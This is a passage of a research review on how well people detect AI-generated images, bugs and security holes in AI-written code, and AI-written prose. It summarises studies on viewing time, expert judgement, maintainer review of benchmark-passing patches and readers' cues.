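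How visible a flaw is seems to matter more than how many there are. For a picture of three students with malformed fingers, 84% of judgements correctly identified it as AI-generated. Only 54% were correct for a picture of a tennis player with a lopsided racket, slack strings and a glitchy pattern on the shirt. A third picture had a malformed hand, an oddly shaped table, faulty wall panels and a face that was too soft, yet only 38% of judgements were correct.

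### Viewing time, scenes and selection

Kamali and colleagues ran their experiment on a public website in 2024, where 50,444 visitors made 749,828 judgements. Of these, 539,749 came from the main phase, which used 149 real photographs and 450 images from the generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All three are *diffusion models*, which gradually turn random noise into a picture. The site told visitors the right answer after each judgement.

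Visitors identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. That works out at a d′ of about 1.35, with almost no bias towards either answer. These figures exclude 72 pictures that visitors judged correctly more than 90% of the time, so visitors did somewhat better on the full set.

A third of the people who judged at least ten pictures got at least nine of their first ten right. If everyone had been guessing, about 1% would have done so.

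#### Viewing time

After a visitor had judged five pictures, the site showed each further picture for a randomly chosen time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no limit. Accuracy on AI images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% by five seconds but then stopped rising. This is probably because a longer search can reveal a flaw that shows an image is AI-generated, while no single detail proves that a photograph is real.

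Some images fooled most people only briefly. Viewers' accuracy on one Stable Diffusion group scene was 27% after one second and 70% after twenty. Unlimited viewing time helped most with functional flaws, raising accuracy by about 18 percentage points over the one-second display, compared with 11 for anatomical or stylistic flaws. Functional flaws are often in the background or in small details, and a viewer with only a second will probably look at the people instead.

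Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found that slower answers were more accurate. But his participants chose their own pace, so the careful ones may have been both slower and more accurate. Kamali set display times at random, which rules out that explanation and gives stronger evidence that looking for longer helps.

#### Kinds of scene

A more complex scene gives the generator more chances to make a mistake. Kamali and colleagues conclude that people do better on such scenes, but the study's averages only partly support this. Accuracy on AI images rose from 72.7% for portraits to 77.2% for full-length pictures of one person, then fell to 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for candid groups, the most complex kind.

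Excluding the easiest pictures may have hidden part of the effect, because the researchers found it harder to avoid obvious flaws in pictures other than portraits. The difference is clearer among the hardest images. About 16% of AI portraits were among the tenth of images that people judged least accurately, compared with only 3% of posed groups. Portraits tend to have blurred backgrounds and simple poses, which leave less to check, and photographers often retouch real portraits.

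#### Choosing the best pictures

The researchers selected the 450 AI images from a pool of more than 3,000, keeping pictures that didn't look AI-generated at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they generated at least 11 new images from the prompt behind each of 39 chosen images, keeping all 482. The chosen images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, accuracy was 37% on the chosen image, compared with 42% on the most convincing new image, 59% on a middling one and 83% on the least convincing.

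The advantage was largest for the most deceptive images. Accuracy was 31 points higher on the new images when it had been between 30% and 50% on the chosen image, but only 4 points higher when it had been above 80%. Some of this pattern would appear even if the researchers had no particular skill at picking realistic images, because an unusually low score is partly due to chance, and new images from the same prompt will usually score closer to average.

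The prompt also affected how easily people identified generated images. Pictures of a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers were consistently easy to identify, while portraits of a blond American academic were hard. Anyone who wants to deceive people can choose a simple subject, generate a dozen versions and post the best. A rater who checks every output of a model also sees the worse versions, so flaws should be easier to find in those outputs than in a test made up of selected images.

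### Marking the flawed region

Researchers can learn more by having people mark the place that looks wrong, the image version of span annotation, than from a yes/no answer, which doesn't reveal what the viewer saw. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to do this with 52 AI-generated pictures. Participants clicked on one or two points they thought showed traces of AI generation and wrote why. The instructions said a trace could be anything that seemed artificial, including an object that didn't fit the scene.

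When an image contained a person, participants chose the person 69.7% of the time, and faces and hands made up 62.3% of what they selected. When the person was famous, even more of the clicks went to the face. People clicked on the background less when it was heavily blurred or when a person was in front of it. These results fit the comments in Kamali's experiment and may help explain why people miss flaws in rackets and shirt patterns when they look quickly.

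Some of the written reasons concerned the quality of the picture, such as faulty lighting or objects that blended into each other. The rest concerned its content, such as a wrong body shape, illegible writing, or a lack of normal imperfections.

Poletti and colleagues then compared the clicks with the image regions that automatic detectors relied on. They drew a circle around every click and added up the circles to map where people had seen a problem. They also trained four detectors and applied 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a detector's decision. To compare two maps, they used *cosine similarity*, which for maps like these is 1 when both have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap.

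The human and machine maps agreed best on images without people, where there were no faces or hands to attract the clicks. The researchers also made separate maps for each kind of written reason. The highest score for any pairing of detector and highlighting method was 0.47 for clicks about picture quality and 0.46 for clicks about content. For narrower reasons, the highest score ranged from 0.43 for the behaviour of famous people down to 0.18 for unnatural backgrounds. A typical pairing would agree less.

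*Human vs. AI* also reports no significant overlap between the areas that people selected and those that most activated a detector. People concentrated on distinct objects, while the detector responded mainly to fine detail and the edges of objects. A detector can thus classify an image correctly from details that a person would never notice, and the regions it highlights may be little help to someone looking for the image's flaws.

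The clicks show where people believe the flaws are, but not how good people are at finding them. Poletti and colleagues had no reference list of real flaws, so a click on a normal ear counted as much as a click on a sixth finger. Every picture was AI-generated, so the study also couldn't measure how often people report flaws in real photographs.

### How newer generators have changed the results

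In 2024, people could often identify even selected AI images, but most later results are worse. For *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people through the Real or Not Quiz, an online game run by Microsoft researchers. Players were right 62% of the time, which would be a d′ of about 0.61 if they had no bias towards either answer.

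In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 participants judged whether images, audio and video were real or AI-generated, in a survey that resembled an online news feed. They were right about the images 49.4% of the time.

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested pictures without people. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults judged 25 real photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. They identified 63.7% of the AI images, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, the top-ranked model in the list the researchers used to choose generators. The average for the other four models works out at about 72%. Detection rates therefore differed widely between generators even though the same people judged all the images. But each model supplied only five images, so one or two unusually convincing pictures could have changed the 29% substantially.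 That figure also doesn't account for how often people mistook real photographs for AI images, so it doesn't show that they did worse than guessing.

Pavão used portraits and other pictures of men and women from Midjourney v7, a newer version than those in Kamali's experiment. His 165 participants correctly identified 51.8% of the AI images and 55.8% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of only about 0.19. Scores on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so some were still easy to judge, while most people misjudged others.

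Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how often US adults spot images from old and new generators. Das reports the results in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. Participants recognised roughly 71% of the images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated, but their hit rate fell to 54% on images from generators that came out in 2025 or later. If Epoch AI selected and tested the old and new images in the same way, this is better evidence of a decline in detection than any comparison between separate studies.

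### Why the percentages are not one series

It is tempting to put these figures in order of date and read them as a steady decline, but the tests differ in too many ways:

| Study | AI images | Real photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Selected pictures of people from three generators | Verified photographs from news and other websites | 76% of AI images, 74% of real ones |
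| Roca and colleagues | Many subjects, several generators | Copyright-free pictures | 62% of all images |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Faces, animals, food and landscapes | Similar subjects | 49.4% of all images |
| Högemann and colleagues | Selected places without people, five generators | Free photo sites Unsplash and Pixabay | 63.7% of AI images |
| Pavão | Most realistic of several attempts with Midjourney v7 | Captioned pictures from the web | 53.8% of all images |
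| Das | Early Midjourney models, then models since 2025 | (Result covers AI images only) | 71%, then 54% of AI images |

The last column mixes hit rates, such as Högemann's 63.7% and Das's 71% and 54%, with accuracy over both kinds of picture, such as Roca's 62%.

Choosing which images to show people can change their scores as much as a new generation of models does. In Kamali's comparison, people were on average 8 points less accurate on selected Midjourney images than on unselected ones from the same prompts, and 17 to 19 points less accurate for the other two generators. Das's figures differ by 17 points. Pavão defends choosing the most realistic pictures by arguing that people who post AI images online do the same. His test is therefore a reasonable guide to how well people spot deceptive posts, but it probably underestimates how well raters do on unselected images.

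The real photographs in a test matter as much as the generated images. Microsoft's set contained 350 real photographs and 700 images from diffusion models, according to PC Gamer, and TechSpot says the real ones came from stock photo libraries. Stock sites such as Unsplash and Pixabay offer many tidy, well-lit pictures. A spotless kitchen on such a site can look more artificial than a badly framed snapshot, so the same viewer may mistake more real photographs for generated ones in one set than in another.

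Studies differ on which subjects are hardest. Players of Microsoft's quiz did best on human portraits and worst on landscapes, while participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* did worst on faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). The paper suggests that people take in a face as a whole and so pay less attention to faulty parts, but this wouldn't explain Microsoft's result. The results may differ simply because Microsoft's quiz had more convincing AI landscapes and the other study had more convincing AI faces.

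The studies also differed in their participants and conditions. Kamali's participants came to a website to test themselves and got feedback after each picture. *As Good as a Coin Toss* gave participants no feedback and didn't tell them how many items were synthetic, because people don't get that information on social media. Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, many of whom probably knew more than most people about AI.

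The evidence still supports a decline, since good generators now make images that most people can't reliably identify as AI-generated. But it isn't enough to give an exact rate of decline or to conclude that visible flaws have vanished from all generated images.

### Images that look "too perfect"

As obvious flaws become rarer, people give vaguer reasons for their suspicions. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' survey wrote 511 explanations for calling a picture AI-generated. Many still mentioned bad geometry, unrealistic lighting or things that made no sense. But people often described images from the newer models as "too perfect" or faintly uncanny, without pointing to a specific flaw.

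Looking too perfect can be evidence that an image is AI-generated. Maruccia's *Fake faces generated by AI are now "too good to be true"* reports that AI-generated faces tend to be unusually symmetrical and average, and that people with exceptional face-recognition ability may be slightly better at using this pattern to spot them. Kamali's stylistic class also includes people who look like models in a photo shoot.

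Real photographs can look like this too, because photographers hire models, arrange lights and smooth skin. One of Kamali's visitors wrote that if a picture wasn't AI, it had to be staged, with film lighting and an actor. The picture was AI-generated and did look staged, but a staged photograph would have looked the same. By contrast, a viewer who flags only hands with six fingers will raise few false alarms, because photographers hardly ever capture such hands.

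According to signal detection theory, the worse viewers are at telling AI images from real photographs, the more real photographs they will wrongly flag in order to catch a given share of AI images. Catching 80% of AI images would mean flagging about 31% of real photographs at the d′ of 1.35 from Kamali's experiment, and about 74% at the d′ of 0.19 from Pavão's test.

Researchers have not shown that people are mistaking real photographs for AI-generated ones more often than before. Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) already made this mistake with about a third of real photographs, when generators were much cruder. Pavão's participants made it 44% of the time, but with different photographs. Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* made the opposite mistake more often. Across images, audio and video, they correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8%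 of the synthetic ones.

How suspicious people are depends partly on the setting. People who visit a site about detecting fakes expect to see some, and visitors to Kamali's website called 63% of pictures fake at the start. They became less inclined to do so after seeing a few answers. Some of their suspicion may have been justified, because for the first few months the site didn't try to show equal numbers of real and AI-generated images.

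People mistake some real photographs for AI-generated images, however carefully researchers balance the test. In Kamali's main set, 72% of judgements called the least convincing real photograph AI-generated. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that some of the hardest pictures in Microsoft's quiz were also real photographs that looked unnatural. A reporter who took a company's deepfake quiz for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* chose a real man as the "fakest-looking" of all.

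A second rater can check a report of a specific, visible flaw. If one person reports that a backpack strap merges into a jacket, another can look at the strap and agree or disagree. If the first person just says that the picture seems too perfect, the second can only add another impression, and the developer still doesn't know what to fix.

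## Finding bugs in generated code

A reviewer who suspects a bug in a program can run the program to check, which isn't possible with a suspicious photograph. But running it only shows what happens for the inputs the reviewer tries, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. The reviewer therefore has to work out which inputs might trigger a bug, and that requires understanding both the code and what it is meant to do.

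### How a reviewer checks a program

A careful review starts with the request, which may be a prompt, a bug report or a *specification* (a detailed description of what the program must do). The reviewer needs to know the right output before looking at the program's output. The reviewer then follows an example input through the code line by line, runs the program to see whether it works at all, and tests whether it gives the right output for particular inputs. Finally, the reviewer goes back to the request and looks for requirements that the code ignores and no test covers.

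Reviewers don't always compare generated code with the prompt. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Some of the code was labelled with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, but only 14 of the 32 used the prompt in their review.

Reviewers also look for more than bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review affected what the program did. The rest mostly improved its structure or documentation, so a long list of review comments may identify few bugs or none.

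### A bug that passes two tests

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that works out how many pages a website needs to display a list. The system writes this (a variant of an example by Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher):

```python
def count_pages(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so the function counts the full pages and adds one more for whatever is left over. The programmer tries it with five items per page:

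| Items | Function's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |

Ten items fill two pages exactly, but the function still adds a third, so the website has an empty last page. This is a *boundary bug*, meaning the code works for ordinary inputs but fails at the edge of a range. The usual fix is to return `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, which is correct in all three cases.

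Anyone who traces the code with ten items will find the bug in seconds, but it is hard to think of trying ten. Only every fifth total causes the error, so a tester who picks two totals at random has a 64% chance of missing it. With 50 items per page, the chance rises to 96%. The students in Wen and colleagues' pilot wrote only a handful of tests, which is enough only if the tester chooses the inputs well. Experienced testers deliberately try zero, one, exact multiples of the page size and very large numbers.

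For zero items, the original function returns one page and the corrected function returns none. Either could be right, depending on whether the website should show an empty page or no page. The code doesn't show which was intended, so the reviewer has to check the request or ask whoever wrote it.

### A bug that only an expert would notice

Other bugs are visible only to someone who knows a rule from outside the program. Zietsman planted several of these in short functions. One function calculates the insurance premium for part of a year by dividing by 365, although the convention it should follow uses the actual number of days in the year. If the annual premium is $1,000 and the customer has 100 days of cover in a leap year, the function returns $273.97 instead of $273.22. Both amounts look reasonable, and the two methods give the same result in an ordinary year. Dividing by 365 would be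 correct if the contract specified it.

Tests don't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule, because writing a test requires knowing the right answer. Someone who thinks insurers always divide by 365 will write tests that expect $273.97, and the function will pass them all.

Sometimes the wrong rule sounds more plausible than the right one. Another of Zietsman's functions requires jets to carry 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30, when the international rule is the reverse. A reviewer without aviation knowledge might well approve the function, since it seems sensible for bigger aircraft to carry more.

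Zietsman tested AI models, not people, as reviewers. The models caught every textbook boundary bug but missed some of the domain bugs. In a first attempt, comments in the code stated the domain rules, so the models only had to compare the code with the comments. Written rules should also help human reviewers find such bugs without already being experts.

### What kinds of bug AI systems produce

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) sorts the bugs reported in 126 studies, the latest from June 2026, into six categories. The last column of this table is an inference from the survey's examples, not one of its findings.

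| Category | Example | Studies reporting it | What reading alone can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Code for text crashes when it meets a number | 83% | Plain slips; subtler errors require the specification or a well-chosen test |
| Stability | A function swaps two list items without checking that both exist | 59% | Missing checks and messy code; slowness may appear only with large inputs |
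| Syntax | A bracket never closes | 48% | Nearly all, but software finds them faster |
| System | A function calls itself forever and runs out of memory | Under 30% | Endless repetition; not a missing file or a wrong setting on another computer |
| Test | A test tries to open a file that doesn't exist | 9% | Wrong expected answers, if the reader knows the right ones |
| Unspecified | Too vague to classify | 7% | Unclear |

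Each percentage in the table is a share of studies. A study that found one unclosed bracket counts as much toward the 48% for syntax as a study that found a thousand, so the table can't show which bugs a reviewer will meet most often. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 85% of the studies, and many of the versions studied are now obsolete. The survey also left out studies mainly about security.

How researchers looked for bugs probably affected what they found. About 39% of the studies ran the code, 35% used software that analyses code without running it, and 28% inspected it manually. Researchers using any of these methods could easily miss code that follows the wrong insurance convention unless someone had already written down the correct one.

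Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use AI-written code. The respondents said most bugs were easy to identify, particularly in an editor that checks code as the programmer types. They had more difficulty when the AI system had misunderstood the request, made an unconfirmed assumption, or left out an edge case. Both worked examples above belong in this harder group. The respondents could only describe bugs they had eventually found, so the hardest ones are missing from their answers.

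AI-generated code sometimes calls functions or imports libraries that don't exist. These look as plausible as invented references in text but are much easier to catch, since the program usually fails as soon as it reaches one.

A reviewer might also rely on tests that the AI system wrote for its own code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, such tests can run and pass but still catch fewer faults than tests written by people. If a system fails to account for exact multiples when it writes `count_pages`, it may easily leave them out of the tests too.

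### Security holes

Security holes are hard to find by testing because the program works properly for ordinary users. It fails only when an attacker does something the programmer didn't expect.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to solve a set of short programming problems with security risks. Most participants were students. Of the 47, 33 could use an AI assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The researchers discarded one vague problem and checked the solutions to the other five by hand:

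| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

These differences are somewhat uncertain. The group without AI was small, so each person in it accounts for about seven percentage points. When the researchers controlled for experience and security training, the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

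The recordings of participants at work are more useful for understanding how people miss a flaw. In the folder task, the program had to refuse to open any file outside "/safedir". One participant accepted the assistant's solution, which checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". That works for most paths, but ".." means "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../private" passes the check even though it leads outside the folder. A simple test with one file inside the folder and one outside would not reveal the flaw.

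Another participant wrote tests to check that the message-signing code was correct and submitted it when it passed, but the solution was insecure. The most common security mistake on this task was a poor source of random numbers, which makes a signature easier to forge but doesn't stop it from working.

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Participants who trusted the assistant more seem to have checked its code less. In the folder task, assistant users with insecure solutions rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions. Most of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, which suggests that these participants edited its code heavily or wrote their own.

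*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises other experiments, which gave mixed results. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 people on one task in C and found only marginal differences in security. In a study of 25 people by Asare and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security on the harder of two problems about computer memory. Serafini and colleagues came closest to testing whether people notice a planted flaw. They rigged a version of ChatGPT to recommend MD5, a method that is no longer secure, to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on its advice.

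None of these results is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for reviewing AI-written code, because the participants were producing programs rather than judging finished ones. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in code that practitioners reviewed, but they were studying eye movements and didn't score whether anyone found the faults. People had also written all of that code, including the parts labelled as AI-generated. Wen and colleagues did have students judge finished AI-written programs, and the students approved more wrong ones after the model was trained with RLHF.

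Estimates of how often AI-generated code has security holes also vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of Python files on GitHub that were attributed to AI tools. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of code ChatGPT had written for developers and found vulnerabilities in only 48 files, or about 2%. These studies checked different code in different ways, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the rater in the earlier example, whose flags were right only 7% of the time when 2% of outputs were flawed, would be right about 74% of the time if 45% were flawed.

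### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A software project's maintainers decide which proposed changes, or patches, to accept. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in existing software and automated tests check the results.

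The main analysis covered patches that had passed these tests. The maintainers knew this but couldn't run the tests themselves, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They could accept the patch or request changes, as in their normal work.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each AI system's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, a system with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

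The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch fixed the problem but broke other code in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long-winded, for instance, or ignored the project's standards.

Only the first two are bugs in the ordinary sense. They show that a patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still not work, just as `count_pages` passes two tests. Quality problems may matter a great deal to the people who maintain the code, but the program can still produce the right output. The mix of problems also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also more rejected over core functionality, while the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality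 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

The maintainers rejected 32% of the 47 human patches, which is a rough estimate of their false-alarm rate if all those patches were sound. But a project can accept a flawed patch, and a sample of 47 leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were over final details. The study can't provide a matching hit rate, because it used the maintainers' own verdicts as the standard and had no separate list of bugs.

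Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. METR didn't choose the patches at random, so this is only a rough check, but in this sample the tests seem to have passed unacceptable patches far more often than they rejected good ones.

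METR doesn't conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable patches. Each system had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality complaints. Newer models have since replaced all five systems in the study, so the rejection rate may be different now.

### Who wrote the program?

People can mistake AI-written bugs for human ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write faulty Java programs that imitated beginners' mistakes. Two annotators judged 196 of these programs, all by Claude Sonnet 4, mixed with 205 faulty ones by real students. They took 164 of the 196 (84%) for students' work.

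The paper doesn't report how often the annotators recognised the real students' programs, so they may have answered "student" nearly every time. The annotators rated the AI's mistakes as more typical of beginners, with an average plausibility of 4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the students' mistakes. The researchers had told the models to include exactly one mistake per program, whereas real students often made several or chose a completely wrong approach.

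### What programmers say about reviewing AI code

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some writers complain that AI produces code faster than people can review it. Others think human review may no longer be necessary, and others worry that programmers who stop reading code closely will no longer understand their own software. The researchers used these opinions to build a theory that AI's effect on software depends mostly on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its reviews.

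This is testimony about code review and doesn't measure how well people do it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the sample overrepresents outspoken early adopters and includes companies promoting their own products. An AI model also did the initial sorting of the documents, and AI may have written some of them. Survey responses can be AI-generated too. In the survey for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), 37% of participants, the largest group, said AI had written between 31% and 60% of the code they reviewed, but the researchers flagged 54 responses as AI-generated.

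Agarwal and colleagues also measured how often people review patches on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted patches by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the figure for human-written patches, about 14%. For 40.1% of the agents' patches, the only person who examined the patch was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for patches by people. Whether agents' patches get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

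## Which kinds of expertise and training help

Suppose a health website publishes an AI-written article about vitiligo, a disease that turns patches of skin white, with an AI-generated portrait of a patient. A dermatologist may notice that the patient's beard is still dark inside a white patch, where the hair usually turns white too. Someone who edits chatbot drafts every day may recognise the article's stock phrases. Someone who is exceptionally good at recognising faces may feel that the patient's face is oddly average.

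The dermatologist knows the subject, the editor knows what AI output is like, and the third person has a perceptual talent. Only the dermatologist is well placed to catch a false statement about the disease. The other two may recognise that the material is AI-generated without knowing whether anything in it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested all three kinds of expertise by asking people to judge whether something was made by a human or by AI.

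### Knowledge of the subject

People can't spot some flaws, such as an insurance premium that follows the wrong convention, unless they know the subject. But people with that knowledge don't always use it.

In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of people with facial vitiligo and asked them to classify each as real or AI-generated. Three were photographs from the web, and ChatGPT-5 had made the other. The dermatologists didn't know how many were AI-generated.

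The synthetic picture had five biological flaws. The eyebrows, moustache and stubble kept their colour where the skin had turned white. The side of the nose had a rectangular block of pigment, and a perfectly straight white stripe ran down from the forehead. The corners of the mouth and the skin around the eyes looked normal, although this form of the disease typically affects both.

Eight of the nine residents (doctors still in training) identified the picture as AI-generated, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. All three nationally recognised vitiligo specialists in the experienced group thought the picture was real.

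The study's accuracy figures imply that the experienced dermatologists wrongly flagged real photographs as fake in 40 of 66 judgements (61%), compared with 12 of 27 (44%) for the residents. The experienced group suspected the real photographs more often than the fake one, so too much trust alone doesn't explain their errors. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that experts may recognise the disease so quickly that they don't examine the picture itself. That could explain why they missed the fake, but not why they suspected so many real photographs.

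The researchers then revealed the answers and asked which features showed that the synthetic picture was fake. All three specialists mentioned the dark hair. No resident named any of the five biological flaws, and those who gave reasons cited odd texture or digital noise. So the residents were better at telling whether a picture was synthetic, while the specialists were better at finding flaws, but only after they had been told which picture was synthetic.

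This result comes from a single synthetic image. The residents may have noticed something peculiar to it, and a different image might have reversed the result. The experienced dermatologists were also older, so their eyesight or their familiarity with digital images could explain the difference. The study is a good reason not to assume that experience helps, but it can't show that experience makes doctors worse at this task. In a study of radiologists, years of experience made no difference.

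Knowing what a particular person looks like may not help much either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* covers pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT makes more convincing pictures of more famous people, whose faces viewers know better, because its training data probably contain more photographs of them.

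### Familiarity with AI output

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI system had written an article. They began with five people of varying backgrounds. Four never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, and did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right.

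The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the editor's, and all of them did about as well. These four are better evidence than the editor because the researchers chose them for their experience, whereas the editor stood out only because of a high score.

The five frequent users each judged 300 articles in batches of 60. Half of the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, an AI model wrote an article of similar length with the same title and subtitle. The readers decided whether a person or AI wrote each article, rated their confidence, highlighted their clues and explained their reasoning in a paragraph. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right.

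On the first batch, the people who used AI for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones (a d′ of about 3.3). The four who didn't use it for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52% (a d′ of about 0.1).

The majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on one article out of 300. It came from OpenAI's o1-Pro, and the majority thought a person had written it. The table shows how many of the 30 AI articles in each batch the readers caught:

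| Source of the AI articles | Majority of five | Weakest reader overall | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% | 90–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 93% | 87–100% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 17% | 90–100% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to avoid detection | 100% | 0% | 87–100% |

For the last batch, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they used, compiled the clues into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed the guidebook. A majority of the readers still identified each article as AI-generated.

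The majority verdict hides the fact that one reader's accuracy fell sharply on o1-Pro's articles. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Another reader, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on words that AI systems overuse. In the Claude batch, this reader missed 20% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

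#### What the frequent users noticed

Readers mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including "not only… but also" constructions and lists of exactly three things. Grammar, originality, quotations and clarity each came up in 20% to 25%. Some readers said that invented experts all spoke in the same voice as the article. One noticed the names the articles used, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's did include an Emily or a Sarah.

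The people who didn't use AI for writing looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users looked for particular words such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-users also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more mistakes.

Frequent users may have learned these cues because each paragraph they request from a chatbot gives them another example of writing they know is AI-generated. Newspaper readers rarely learn whether AI wrote what they are reading.

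The frequent users' cues could still mislead them. When they wrongly flagged a human-written article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically a word like "delve".

#### How far the result reaches

Russell and colleagues tested only American English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from professional publications. Newer models have since replaced all three that they used, and the words that chatbots overuse may have changed too. The majority of the five readers coped well with two changes of model, but one did not, so a reader who does well on one model may not do well on the next.

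The frequent users' experience with AI included editing or writing text. People who do that may be more careful readers, and nine people are too few to tell whether careful reading or frequent AI use explains the result.

The study also doesn't show that these readers would catch factual errors. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate accuracy, because the readers seldom used it as a clue.

Using AI often may not be enough to learn to spot AI-written text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used AI, then tested how well they could detect text by GPT-4o. Frequent users did no better than the others. However, the question covered any use of AI, and asking a chatbot for recipes probably teaches people less about its style than editing its drafts does. The passages were also only about 100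 words long.

Accurate beliefs about AI writing seemed to help. Among the Czech participants who received no feedback during the test, those who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically got more answers right. This fits Russell's finding that people unfamiliar with AI writing were wrong about its grammar.

### A talent for faces

*Super-recognisers* are people who score far above average on several tests of recognising and matching faces. Some police forces use them to identify suspects, so researchers have asked whether they can also spot AI-generated faces.

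James Dunn and colleagues tested how well 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people could spot AI-generated faces, after screening out faces with obvious flaws. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces*, ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and super-recognisers did slightly better than ordinary participants. Some ordinary participants beat some super-recognisers.

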